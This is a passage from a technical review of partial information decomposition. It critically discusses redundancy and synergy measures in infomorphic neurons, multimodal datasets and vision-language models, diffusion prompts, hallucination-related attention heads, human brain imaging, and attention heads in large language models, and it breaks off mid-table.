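In the digit classifier, representational complexity fell as accuracy rose, but it was unclear whether one caused the other. With infomorphic neurons, researchers can change the weight on an atom, retrain the network and compare the results. Removing the reward for {F}{C} lowers accuracy, so the learning rule depends on that term.

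Schneider and colleagues changed the learning rule by removing terms from the objective. This doesn't isolate the effect of a single atom, because all the atoms of a neuron depend on the same connection weights, so changing the reward for one usually changes the others too. The experiment also doesn't show that networks trained with backpropagation rely on the same atoms. Because no neurons were removed from the trained network, it doesn't show whether the neighbours could replace a lost neuron either.

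Successful training is also weak evidence that $I_{sx}$ measures redundancy correctly, because a training objective only has to move the weights in a useful direction. Matthias and colleagues cite infomorphic networks as a case where PID quantities are useful even if their interpretation is disputed, for example when atoms are negative.

Objectives found by search are also hard to interpret because a search can find weights that work without showing that the task requires them. Networks trained with the two objectives that Blümel and colleagues highlight store 1.68 and 1.70 patterns per neuron, a difference within the uncertainty. Yet one objective penalises the unique information from the teaching signal (−0.27), while the other rewards it (+0.48) more strongly than it rewards redundancy (+0.25).

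The searches also weaken the claim that learning is purely local. No error signal passes back through the network during training, but the searches chose the neurons' objective based on the accuracy of whole networks. In Schneider and colleagues' main experiments, every hidden neuron also received the label directly. Replacing the label with feedback from the output layer reduced accuracy in a layer of 100 neurons, though larger layers still did well.

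Evidence from deeper networks is preliminary. A network with hidden layers of 1,600 and 400 neurons reached 97.7% accuracy on MNIST, only 0.2 percentage points more than a network with a single hidden layer of 2,000 neurons. The objective had been tuned for one hidden layer, so using different objective weights for each layer might improve accuracy. No results have yet been reported on a task that requires a deep network.

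Each added input class sharply increases the number of atoms and the data needed to estimate them. Makkeh and colleagues suggest neurons with four classes, which would have 166 atoms to weight. Binning is already a problem with three, since 20 bins per input give 8,000 combinations and a batch contains only 1,024 examples. Accuracy barely changed with batch size, so the learning rule works despite having so few examples, but the atoms it calculates during training may be poor estimates.

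The gradient also ignores the fact that changing the weights moves examples between bins. Schneider and colleagues' only justification for this is that the results are good. Blümel and colleagues used bins with soft edges, which let the gradient account for this movement. Their method still has to estimate a full joint distribution for each neuron, and it makes 5,000 passes through the patterns, whereas the Hebbian rule needs one. They consider it biologically implausible in this form.

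*Redundancy and Synergy in Multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell Order* (Kolchinsky, 2026) offers a possible way to avoid bins. For Gaussian variables, it calculates redundancy and synergy directly from covariance matrices, with up to a thousand dimensions or sources. Unlike $I_{sx}$, its redundancy measure would not give credit to unrelated inputs. Kolchinsky suggests using these quantities as objectives for neurons with continuous outputs, but has not yet trained a network with them.

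## Images with text: redundancy and synergy between modalities

The sources in a decomposition can also be whole inputs rather than neurons. Someone judging whether a remark is sarcastic can use the words, the tone of voice and the speaker's face, which are kinds of input that machine-learning researchers call modalities. Before building a model, researchers want to know whether two modalities provide the same information, provide different information or are informative only in combination. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng et al., 2023) made PID practical for this question. It takes two modalities as the sources and the label as the target, and uses the BROJA definition.

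### Two estimators

BROJA searches the set $\Delta_P$ of distributions that keep each modality's relation to the label fixed. For discrete data, Liang and colleagues do this by convex programming, in an estimator named CVX:

$$\max_{Q\in\Delta_P} H_Q(Y|X_1,X_2)$$

The label's entropy is the same throughout $\Delta_P$, so this minimises the joint information. Because the problem is convex, the solver can't get stuck in a local optimum. CVX can handle about 100 values per variable, so images and sound must first be clustered or binned.

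For larger data, the learned estimator BATCH works on a few hundred examples at a time:

1. Two neural networks convert the modalities into vectors. Their products fill a table with an entry for every pairing of one example's first modality, another's second modality and a possible label.
2. Two classifiers, each trained on one modality, predict the label. The algorithm rescales the table's rows and columns until it agrees with both classifiers, which keeps it close to $\Delta_P$.
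3. Gradient steps adjust the two networks to maximise $R-S$ in the table. At the maximum, the table has no synergy, so this value is the redundancy. The other atoms follow by subtraction.

Both estimators gave the exact atoms for AND, OR and XOR. A harder test used high-dimensional data built from three hidden vectors, one private to each modality and one common to both. When the label depended only on the common vector, BATCH estimated 0.29 bits of redundancy, against a reference value of 0.58. When the label depended on the two private vectors together, BATCH estimated 0.15 bits of synergy and 0.11 of redundancy, against a reference of 0.56 bits of pure synergy. CVX gave even smaller totals. The estimators ranked the atoms correctly in these cases, but the amounts were far from the reference values.

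Part of the gap may come from the reference values, which are based on how the labels were made rather than on the BROJA definition. Under BROJA, independent sources can have redundancy, as they do in the AND gate. But the total information doesn't depend on the definition, and BATCH recovered only about half of it.

Zhao, Liang and colleagues developed their normalizing-flow estimator because CVX and BATCH scale poorly to continuous, high-dimensional data. The largest studies of vision-language models in 2026 still use BATCH.

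### What a dataset requires

Liang and colleagues profiled real datasets and compared the results with human ratings. Three annotators per dataset scored 50 examples for each kind of interaction. In the table, the annotators' scores are rescaled to match the estimated total.

| Dataset | Estimated $R$, $U_1$, $U_2$, $S$ | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (MUStARD) | 0.14, 0.01, 0.01, 0.30 | 0.13, 0.17, 0.04, 0.16 |
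| Humour (UR-FUNNY) | 0.03, 0.04, 0.01, 0.08 | 0.04, 0.05, 0.03, 0.04 |
| Sentiment (MOSEI) | 0.26, 0.49, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.32, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 |
| Digits seen and heard (AV-MNIST) | 0.10, 0.97, 0.03, 0.08 | 0.57, 0.61, 0, 0 |
| Questions about photographs (VQA 2.0) | 0.79, 0.87, 0, 4.92 | 0, 0, 0, 6.58 |
| Questions about simple scenes (CLEVR) | 0.55, 0.48, 0, 5.16 | 0, 0, 0, 6.19 |

Answering questions about images relies mostly on synergistic information, because neither the question nor the image is enough on its own. Liang and colleagues count four datasets in which the type of information with the largest value is also the one annotators rated highest, but the table shows only three, because annotators rated redundancy highest for sentiment.

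The sarcasm result is less certain than it looks. Liang and colleagues attribute the high synergy to contradictions between what people say and how they say it. But the annotators scored synergy and the words alone almost equally, and their agreement on those two scores was slightly worse than chance. Their ratings also measure something slightly different from information in bits. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023), a companion study, defines redundancy for annotators as how similar the predictions are from each modality alone and from both together.

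The estimated atoms give $S-R = 0.16$ bits, and each modality alone provides 0.15 bits, so every decomposition without negative atoms puts the synergy between 0.16 and 0.31 bits. This limits how much the choice of BROJA matters. Two cues whose errors are independent, like the two witnesses in an earlier example, can have BROJA synergy, but never more synergy than redundancy. Synergy exceeds redundancy here, so if the estimates are accurate, words and delivery interact.

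The atoms also depend on how the sources are defined. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of points scattered around opposite centres in a plane. If the sources are the horizontal and vertical coordinates, they share information whenever the centres lie on a diagonal. If the sources are the direction and signed distance from the origin, the redundancy is zero. This change of coordinates mixes the two original sources, but re-encoding each modality separately, without loss, leaves the BROJA atoms unchanged. The practical danger is feature extraction that loses information. For example, if the audio features leave out pitch, any synergy that depends on pitch disappears from the profile.

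### What a model uses

To profile a model, Liang and colleagues keep the inputs and replace the true label with the model's prediction. The totals are higher for models than for datasets because the inputs fully determine a model's prediction, while real labels are noisy.

On average, ten fusion architectures captured 0.41 bits of redundancy, 0.37 bits of unique information and 0.21 bits of synergy. Liang and colleagues conclude that synergy is the hardest to learn. However, average accuracy was 68% both on the datasets that required synergy and on those that required unique information. The estimator, BATCH, had also recovered a smaller share of the synergy than of the redundancy in the synthetic data, so some of the apparent difficulty may come from the estimator.

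The profiles predicted how much performance fell when a modality was missing. The drop had a correlation of 0.8 with that modality's unique information and, where unique information was near zero, a correlation of 0.73 with synergy.

They also used the profiles to choose an architecture. For a new dataset, they found the most similar of ten synthetic datasets and took the three architectures that had worked best on it. These reached 95% of the best available accuracy on the sarcasm data and at least 98.5% on the five other real datasets. The method is useful if this result holds up. But the percentages are hard to interpret without a random baseline, because three architectures picked at random from ten would include the best one 30% of the time and would often come close.

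### Large vision-language models

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied BATCH to 26 open models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. The sources are the image and the text of a multiple-choice question, and the target is the model's own answer. To find what the model would answer from one source alone, they replaced the embeddings of the other (the vectors that represent it inside the model) with random noise of the same mean and spread.

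Redundancy and the image's unique information were small throughout. On MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture, models with more synergy were more accurate (rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.74). The correlations were weaker on a medical benchmark (0.43) and on one about relations between objects (0.36). The Qwen-VL and InternVL models consistently had more synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian relied more on the text.

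The synergy that Xiu and colleagues interpret as fusion of the two modalities may reflect little more than use of the image, including in the models they call "fusion-centric". With noise in place of the text, the model sees neither the question nor the options, so the image alone can hardly determine the answer, and $R$ and $U_1$ are close to zero almost by construction. Since $I(X_1;Y|X_2)=U_1+S$, the synergy is then roughly the information the image adds once the question is known. This would explain why models with more synergy lost more accuracy when Xiu and colleagues removed the image (a correlation of 0.81 on MMBench). The choice of BROJA is also almost irrelevant here, because all non-negative decompositions agree when one source provides no information alone.

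The noise runs are also a problem because PID assumes that the probabilities given the text alone are an average over the real images that could accompany it, and a model's output given noise may not match that average. In one example, Gemma 3 correctly identified Massachusetts on a map but favoured Vermont in the text-only run. Xiu and colleagues still attribute a large amount of unique information about the answer to the text. They acknowledge that the atoms are valid only for this probe.

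They also tested three ways of condensing the embeddings into one vector, and the main atoms hardly changed. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the condensed vectors only guide BATCH's search and the model's three predictions were the same each time.

Using the model's answer as the target ignores whether that answer is correct. A model that is confidently wrong can have as much information in its profile as one that is right. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) instead uses the true label as the target and decomposes the information that the image and question representations carry about it at each layer of LLaVA models. It compresses the activations, transforms them to be Gaussian and applies a Gaussian PID. This measures the information about the label that is available in a layer, including information the model never uses. To test whether visual information passes through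 the question's representation, the study also blocks attention between the image and the question and measures how the atoms change.

*GeoPID* (2026) measures information by the rank of the representation matrices (the number of independent directions they span) instead of estimating probabilities. This removes BATCH's approximation error, but rank is a different quantity from bits of information about a target.

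### Video, sound and retraining

In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the question as context instead of a source. They decompose $I(V,A;Y|T)$, the information that video and audio provide about the model's answer once the text is given. This avoids asking a model to answer a question it has not seen.

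In three models that process video and sound, synergy was only 10–13% of this information, even on questions about music videos that were meant to require both. Unique visual information was the largest part. Fang and colleagues call the low synergy a sensory synergy bottleneck in the models. But removing the sound lowered accuracy on those questions by only 1.6 to 4 points, so many of the questions the models answer correctly may not need sound. Using the true answers as the target of the decomposition would help show whether the low synergy reflects a limitation of the models or of the questions.

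PID has also been used to guide fine-tuning. Training examples counted three times as much if combining image and text sharpened the model's prediction but the example's current synergy was low, and half as much if the text dominated. On the MMStar benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.3%, compared with 62.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 63.0% when a simple image-removal test chose the examples. Most of the benefit over ordinary fine-tuning may come from PID, but the 1.3-point margin over the simpler test is small (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4 points). Gemma3-12B, which relies heavily on text, fell from 56.2% to 54.3%.

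Fang and colleagues broadly reproduced Xiu and colleagues' patterns in 20 vision-language models. They used the same estimator and a similar noise probe, so their results are stronger evidence that the measurements are consistent than that the interpretation of them is correct.

### Prompt words as sources

Diffusion models can generate a picture from a text prompt by removing noise step by step. *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (2023) measured how much information a word provides about each pixel by comparing the model's noise predictions with and without that word. The squared difference, summed over noise levels, gives a map of where the word matters.

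In *DiffusionPID*, Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024) extended this to pairs of words in Stable Diffusion 2.1. For example, "bat" and "baseball" are synergistic, because together they select the sports equipment rather than the animal. Zawar and colleagues also paired 188 occupations with "male" and "female" and took higher redundancy as a sign of bias. On a scale from 0 to 1, "doctor" scored 0.87 with "male" and 0.09 with "female", while "teacher" scored 0.10 and 0.42.

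The direction fits familiar stereotypes, but the redundancy function is an unreliable basis for judging the size of the effect. Like Finn and Lizier's pointwise measure, it subtracts the smallest misinformative part from the smallest informative part. Zawar and colleagues take the words' probabilities from a separate language model, BERT. If one word is common enough to give both minima, the redundancy equals that word's own information about the picture. The redundancy could then differ between "male" and "female" even if neither word shares any information with the occupation. Riedl and Rosas cite later work on diffusion transformers, a newer design, in which synergy between parts of the prompt tracks how several elements are combined into one image.

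### Hallucination and "synergy heads"

Vision-language models sometimes hallucinate, describing things that aren't in the picture. In *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in attention heads, the parts of each layer that gather information from other positions in the input. Their method, HEAL, first discards heads that fail either of two tests.

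The causal test replaces one head's output with matched noise and measures how much the direction of the layer's output changes. A head is causally redundant if its effect is more than three standard deviations below the layer's average. The informational test leaves the head in place and masks both its image and text inputs with noise. If the head's own output hardly changes, the head is informationally redundant.

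The first test finds heads that can be removed individually with little effect on the layer, whatever the reason, and the second finds heads that respond to neither modality. Neither test checks for duplicates, so both could miss two heads that carry identical information about the image.

Qin and colleagues removed each filter in turn and measured LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 score on POPE. This score accounts for both missed and invented objects.

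| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Both filters | 87.84 |
| Without the causal filter, in one comparison | 86.89 |
| Without the causal filter, in another | 87.89 |
| Without the informational filter | 87.65 |

The two results without the causal filter should be the same, but they differ by exactly one point, which suggests a misprint. The higher figure seems more likely to be correct. Qin and colleagues report that the heads' causal scores are close to normally distributed, in which case the filter discards only about one head in 740. Accuracy also rose steadily as they loosened the threshold. If the higher figure is correct, neither filter makes more difference than the variation between runs, which is about 0.3 points.

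HEAL then sorts the remaining heads by how much of their output remains when only the image or only the text is intact. It calls heads without a clear preference "synergy heads". The name is misleading because a head that gets the same information from both modalities would qualify, while an XOR-like head, which gets nothing from either alone, would have no ratio to classify it by. Qin and colleagues calculate a separate synergy score, but they note that it approximates $S-R$ rather than synergy itself, and the sorting relies mainly on the single-modality scores.

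In these mixed heads, the ratio of visual to language information was 0.43:0.54 for correct words and 0.28:0.62 for hallucinated ones. HEAL rescales the two contributions to a chosen balance as the model generates text. With equal weights, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 51.0% to 36.9%. On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, the hallucination rate on a different benchmark fell only from 17.5% to 16.6%.

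The intervention reduces hallucination, but the results fit poorly with the explanation that hallucination comes from too small a visual share. When Qin and colleagues set that share to 0.3, close to the value they had measured for hallucinated words, the rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B still fell to 39.0%, which is 85% of the full improvement. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same setting reduced the rate from 27.2% to 23.8%, compared with 23.3% at the best setting. Most of the benefit must come from something other than restoring the balance, perhaps from holding it steady across heads and words.

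## The human brain: redundant sensory regions and synergistic association regions

Unlike a vision-language model, a person resting in a brain scanner gives no answer to use as the target of a decomposition. In *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (2022), Luppi, Mediano and colleagues therefore used the brain's next state. They concluded that sensory and motor regions rely mainly on redundant information, while the association regions that support memory, planning and social thought form a synergistic core.

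### Sixteen atoms for two regions at two moments

Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) has two sources and two targets, whereas ordinary PID has a single target. Here the sources are the present activity of two brain regions, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the targets are their activity a moment later, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. ΦID decomposes $I(X_1,X_2;Y_1,Y_2)$, the information that the pair's present activity carries about its future activity.

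Any piece of this information is redundant, unique to region 1, unique to region 2 or synergistic in the present, and it can take any of the same four forms in the future. That makes 4 × 4 = 16 atoms. Four examples:

| Atom | Who provides the information now | Who provides it a moment later |
|---|---|---|
| $R\to R$ | either region | either region |
| $R\to U_1$ | either region | only region 1 |
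| $U_1\to U_2$ | only region 1 | only region 2 |
| $S\to S$ | only both together | only both together |

The second is often called erasure, according to *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation* (Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano, 2026). The third is a transfer from one region to the other. A pure example of $S\to S$ is a pair of coins that are flipped again at every step but always keep the same parity. Neither coin alone predicts anything, but together they perfectly predict their future parity.

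The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute nine ordinary mutual informations, between region 1, region 2 or both now and region 1, region 2 or both later.
2. Compute six ordinary redundancies. Three are what the two present states share about the future of region 1, of region 2 and of the pair. The other three run backwards in time.
3. Fix the sixteenth quantity, $R\to R$, with a redundancy function, then subtract upwards through the lattice as in ordinary PID.

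Luppi and colleagues use MMI throughout, so $R\to R$ is the smallest of the four values $I(X_i;Y_j)$.

They keep only $R\to R$ and $S\to S$. They interpret $R\to R$ as robustness, because the system's future can be predicted equally well from either region, and $S\to S$ as integration. These two atoms are meant to complement measures such as transfer entropy, which already describe how information moves from one region to another.

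### From pairs of regions to a gradient

Luppi and colleagues' main data are functional MRI scans of 100 young adults at rest. Functional MRI tracks neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. The scanner took an image every 0.72 seconds for 15 minutes. The researchers divided the brain into 232 regions and applied the decomposition to all 26,796 pairs of regions.

For each of 232 brain regions, researchers added up its synergy with every other region and ranked the totals. They did the same for redundancy, then subtracted each region's redundancy rank from its synergy rank. A region that ranks 200th from the bottom for synergy and 50th from the bottom for redundancy scores +150. A positive score means that the region ranks higher for synergy than for redundancy, though it may still have more redundancy than synergy. Researchers later applied the same ranking to attention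 heads in language models.

The scores form a gradient from redundancy to synergy. Redundancy ranks higher in motor and touch areas, most visual areas and the salience network, which includes the insula. Synergy ranks higher in the default mode network, which is active when people remember things or think about others, and in the fronto-parietal control network. Luppi and colleagues compared the gradient with an automated summary of thousands of published brain-imaging studies. The redundant end matched studies of hearing, vision and motion, and the synergistic end matched studies of social cognition, memory and cognitive control.

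They also treated each set of atoms as a network, with regions as nodes and the amount of synergy or redundancy as the strength of each connection.

| | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean strength within a subnetwork | 0.087 | 2.41 |
| Mean strength between subnetworks | 0.026 | 2.47 |
| Mean strength with a direct white-matter connection | 0.074 | 2.43 |
| Mean strength without one | 0.029 | 2.46 |
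| Global efficiency | 0.07 | 2.47 |
| Modularity | 0.29 | 0.003 |
| Correlation with functional connectivity | 0.62 | −0.29 |

Global efficiency measures how short the paths between regions are, counting strong connections as short. Modularity measures how well the network splits into separate groups. Functional connectivity, the usual measure in this field, is the correlation between two regions' signals. Luppi and colleagues conclude that redundancy keeps the same information available within specialised modules, while synergy combines information across the whole brain.

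The efficiency and modularity figures support this conclusion less than they appear to. Synergy is large and almost the same for every pair of regions. In such a network the direct path is always the shortest, so efficiency is just the average connection strength, and modularity is low because there are no distinct groups. Luppi and colleagues ran a check in which they divided each atom by the pair's total information, but this doesn't remove the large difference in level between synergy and redundancy.

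### How MMI finds synergy between unrelated signals

The near-uniform synergy could arise without any integration. If two unrelated signals each provide 1 bit about their own next state and nothing about the other's, the natural decomposition has 1 bit in each of $U_1\to U_1$ and $U_2\to U_2$. MMI gives those two bits, but also 1 bit each to $R\to S$ and $S\to R$, −1 bit to each of four other atoms, and 2 bits to $S\to S$. The extra atoms cancel, so the total is still 2 bits, but a researcher who looks only at $S\to S$ would conclude that the pair is completely synergistic.

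This is the two-coin copy with the signals' joint future as the target. If one signal provides $a$ bits about its own future and the other provides $b$ bits about its own, with $a\le b$, then $S\to S$ is $2a$ bits.

Correlated signals behave similarly. Suppose that two Gaussian signals are equally predictable, each providing $a$ bits about its own next state, and that they are correlated but neither helps to predict the other once the other's own past is known. Let $g$ be the information each provides about the other's next state when taken alone. Then

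$$R\to R=g,\qquad S\to S=2a-g$$

Synergy falls by exactly as much as redundancy rises, although nothing passes between the signals. The brain scans show close to the same trade-off. Pairs of regions within a subnetwork have 0.061 more redundancy and 0.06 less synergy than pairs between subnetworks. Pairs with a direct white-matter connection have 0.045 more redundancy and 0.03 less synergy than pairs without one. So the finding that synergy is stronger between subnetworks may largely restate the finding that redundancy is stronger within them.

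Scan processing probably contributes to the high level of synergy. Luppi and colleagues kept only slow fluctuations, between 0.008 and 0.09 Hz. If a signal has equal power across that band, its values in successive images correlate at 0.97. Two unrelated signals of this kind would have an MMI synergy of about 2.8 nats, slightly more than the values in the table if those are also in nats. This estimate assumes a lag of one image and ignores their later attempt to remove the delay that blood flow adds. They found similar gradients without that step.

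Luppi and colleagues justify MMI by noting that most definitions of redundancy agree for Gaussian variables. That result requires a one-dimensional target, but the joint future of two regions has two dimensions. They also repeated the main analyses after reducing each signal to two values, above or below its mean, and found the same patterns. This is a useful check on the Gaussian model, but it doesn't test the choice of MMI. Repeating the analyses with a measure that finds no redundancy when the target is a copy of two independent sources would be more informative, because $S\to S$ would then be zero for the two unrelated signals.

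### Macaques, cortical expansion and genes

To test whether synergy is especially important in humans, Luppi and colleagues compared the 100 people with 10 awake macaques scanned in 19 sessions. Average synergy as a share of total information was 0.937 in humans and 0.901 in macaques, while the share for redundancy was about the same in both, at 0.012 and 0.011. The macaque gradient looked broadly similar to the human one, except that redundancy ranked higher than synergy in the macaque prefrontal cortex, an area that is among the most synergistic in humans.

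Synergy was still higher in humans than in macaques when Luppi and colleagues simulated human scans at the macaque scanner's slower rate of one image every 2.6 seconds. It was also higher in the 28 people whose overall functional connectivity fell within the macaque range.

Neither check addresses how MMI behaves. For two unrelated signals, the synergistic share is $2a/(a+b)$, which depends only on how similar the signals are in how well each predicts itself. The share is 0.937 when the less predictable signal has 88% of the other's self-information, and 0.901 when it has 82%. The difference between species could therefore arise because human regions fluctuate at more similar speeds. Differences in scan quality could also explain it, since Rebbin and colleagues cite evidence that noise hides synergy before it hides redundancy.

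The evolutionary argument also rests on comparisons between brain maps. Across 57 regions of the left hemisphere, the gradient had a correlation of 0.40 with how much each region has expanded relative to the chimpanzee brain. It had a correlation of 0.48 with the activity of 405 brain genes associated with stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast in human evolution. Both results held up when tested against 10,000 randomly rotated brain maps, which accounts for the tendency of neighbouring regions to resemble each other.

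Luppi and colleagues then checked whether artificial gradients could produce the same correlations. In one version, they replaced the synergy ranks with random ones that had the same negative correlation with the redundancy ranks. In another, they scrambled the timing of each region's fluctuations, which preserves how well a region predicts itself but removes its correlations with other regions.

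| Brain map | Real gradient | Random synergy ranks | Scrambled signals | Functional connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical expansion | 0.40 | −0.18 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| Fast-changing brain genes | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.38 |
| Glucose use beyond what oxygen use predicts | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.26 | −0.11 |
| Diversity of neurotransmitter receptors | 0.54 | 0.54 | −0.16 | −0.52 |
| Synapse density (second component) | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.21 | −0.13 |

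The cortical expansion result has the strongest support, because functional connectivity and the two artificial gradients all fail to reproduce it. The gene result also holds, although functional connectivity alone captures a good part of it. The receptor result doesn't support synergy, since random ranks reproduce it equally well. The correlation with synapse density was weak and fell just short of significance in the rotation test.

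The scrambled signals provide the best evidence against the self-prediction concern, but they don't fully resolve it, because both the synergy and redundancy ranks came from scrambled data. Smooth signals show larger chance correlations, so the scrambled redundancy ranks may also reflect self-prediction, and subtracting one set of ranks from the other could cancel its effect. Combining the scrambled synergy ranks with the real redundancy ranks would be a stricter test.

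Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano reach a related conclusion about evolution. They propose a geometric definition of synergy, partly because researchers haven't settled on which existing redundancy measure to use. They apply it to the brain anatomy of more than 100 mammal species, and their results suggest more distributed computation in the human neocortex. This gives the general idea some support, but it doesn't confirm the macaque comparison, because anatomy across species is a different kind of data from activity within one brain.

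### Anaesthesia and disorders of consciousness

In *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*, Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach and found that the synergistic regions integrated less information in people under general anaesthesia and in patients with disorders of consciousness. *Competitive interactions shape brain dynamics and computation across species* likewise describes synergy as diminished when drugs cause loss of consciousness.

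Finding the same result in two very different causes of unconsciousness is stronger evidence than finding it in only one. But these conditions can also change the speed and regularity of brain activity, and under MMI any change in how well regions predict themselves changes the synergy. To attribute the decline to reduced integration, researchers would need to compare states in which regions predict themselves equally well.

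### An atlas from magnetoencephalography

Gutknecht and colleagues mapped the cortex without a redundancy function. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields produced by neural activity and so does not depend on the slow response of blood flow. They reconstructed the activity of 62 cortical regions from six-minute recordings of 54 healthy adults resting with their eyes open.

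For each region, the target is its next state and the sources are the pasts of the other 61 regions. The analysis conditions on the target's own past, so it measures transfer entropy. The formulas for the average degrees of redundancy and vulnerability, $\bar r$ and $\bar v$, use transfer entropies in place of mutual informations but are otherwise unchanged.

| | Functional MRI study | MEG study |
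|---|---|---|
| Sources | two regions | 61 regions |
| Target | next state of the same two regions | next state of one other region |
| Target's own past | counts as a source | removed by conditioning |
| Redundancy function | MMI | none |
| Statistical model | Gaussian, repeated with two-valued signals | linear and Gaussian |

The third row, for correlated signals that don't influence each other, matters most. Their transfer entropy is zero, but MMI gives a synergy of $2a-g$.

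Averaged across regions, $\bar r$ was 2.88 (range 1.76 to 3.91) and $\bar v$ was 0.55 (range 0.49 to 0.67). If no atom is negative, a $\bar v$ of 0.55 means that at least 45% of the incoming information survives the loss of any one source region. Incoming information is therefore quite robust everywhere in the cortex. This is consistent with the 94% synergy in the functional MRI data because the two percentages refer to different information.

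The two maps broadly agree. Redundancy was highest in sensorimotor and parietal cortex, and vulnerability was highest in orbitofrontal and cingulate cortex, which Gutknecht and colleagues consider consistent with the earlier gradient. The agreement on sensorimotor redundancy is more convincing than the agreement on synergy, since the two studies used different signals and definitions. The agreement on synergy is weaker because vulnerable information isn't the same as synergistic information when there are more than two sources, and because the parietal cortex, where redundancy was also highest, contains parts of both networks that the functional MRI study placed at the synergistic end. A region-by-region correlation between the two maps would show how closely they agree.

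The MEG map is also an average that fits some people poorly. Gutknecht and colleagues correlated each person's map with the average of everyone else's. The median correlation was 0.37 for redundancy and 0.19 for vulnerability, and about a quarter of the participants had a negative correlation for vulnerability. MEG sensors also pick up mixtures of nearby activity that reconstruction can't fully separate, so some of the redundancy may come from the same signal appearing in several neighbouring regions.

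### What the maps can say about mechanism

Neuroscientists usually want to know how a region handles information about something, such as a picture or a decision. Both studies instead measure information about the brain's own future activity, so neither can show that a region integrates information about the outside world. Results can look quite different when the analysis includes a stimulus. Rebbin and colleagues describe an MEG study of people who watched and listened to speech. A region of the left temporal lobe carried mainly redundant information about sound and lip movements. The left motor cortex carried synergistic information about them, even though motor areas are at the redundant end of the resting gradient. In macaques, both redundancy and synergy rose in frontal and parietal areas during movement, and redundancy rose more.

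As with hidden neurons, studying only pairs misses the information that larger groups provide together. In *Multivariate information theory uncovers synergistic subsystems of the human cerebral cortex*, Varley, Pope and colleagues (2023) used O-information to search larger groups and found synergistic groups of regions that functional connectivity misses. The Gaussian model also misses XOR-like synergy, as in the mouse recordings.

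The scale of measurement can reverse a result. Each point in a functional MRI image averages signals from 100,000 to a million neurons, while studies of small circuits record tens or hundreds. Rebbin and colleagues report that, in electrode recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, synergy was higher within a column of neurons than between columns, so it declined with distance. Luppi and colleagues found the opposite across the whole human brain. Both results may be right at their own scale, but if so, synergy between regions is poor evidence about what the neurons inside them compute.

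An early version of the functional MRI study made a stronger claim than the published one. Neuroskeptic (2020), in *The "Synergistic Core" of the Human Brain?*, quotes it as calling synergistic interactions "the fundamental drivers of complex human cognition". The study does not show that these interactions drive cognition, because all its evidence consists of correlations between maps or differences between groups. Rebbin and colleagues suggest a plausible mechanism, in which synergy reflects computing a result from several inputs and redundancy reflects broadcasting it, but they consider interventions essential for establishing this mechanism.

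Gutknecht and colleagues propose one such test, predicting that disturbing highly vulnerable regions will have effects that are more widespread or harder to compensate for. But their measure describes the information a region receives, not the information it sends, so it more directly predicts that a highly vulnerable region will be affected most when one of its source regions becomes inactive.

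## Attention heads in large language models: the reported synergistic core

The ranking that Luppi and colleagues used for brain regions needs only a signal from each unit over time, so it also works for a language model. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), including Luppi, applied it to attention heads in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They found the most synergistic heads in the middle layers and the most redundant in the early and late layers. They call the middle layers a synergistic core, after the one in the human brain. They also damaged and retrained selected heads, which provided a kind of evidence that the brain scans could not.

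### From head outputs to ranks

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, every attention head outputs a vector. The analysis has five steps:

1. Give the model 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: correcting grammar, labelling parts of speech, simple arithmetic, common sense, creative thinking and social understanding.
2. Let it generate 100 tokens per prompt, and record the length (L2 norm) of each head's output vector at every token.
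3. Apply ΦID to every pair of heads. The sources are the two lengths at one token, and the targets are the two lengths at the next.
4. Keep only $S\to S$ as synergy and $R\to R$ as redundancy, and average each over the prompts and over all of a head's partners.
5. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract the second rank from the first.

The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, plus DeepSeek V2 Lite. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, the units were not heads but experts, which are parallel subnetworks. The model uses only a few of them for each token.

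In every model, the average score was highest in the middle layers. The score is relative, as it was for the brain regions. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also rescaled each model's curve to run from 0 to 1, which makes the shapes easier to compare but hides how large the differences are.

Pythia-1B, a model with public snapshots from throughout its training, didn't show this pattern at the earliest steps but developed it gradually. The transformer architecture alone therefore doesn't produce the pattern, but this result doesn't identify which part of what the model learned is responsible.

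A separate group, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), reported much the same pattern in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They used the same head lengths and the same two atoms on three Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with ten school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. In Qwen3-4B the synergistic region began earlier, which they attribute to the model having fewer layers, but it has 36, the same number as Qwen3-8B. When they analysed the other main part of each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), instead of the heads, they found a gradual shift from redundancy to synergy with depth rather than a sharp middle peak.

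### Ablation, noise and fine-tuning

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ran four interventions. MATH is a benchmark of competition mathematics problems.

| Intervention | Units changed | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, 60 prompts | a growing share, most synergistic first | five random orders | larger change in output |
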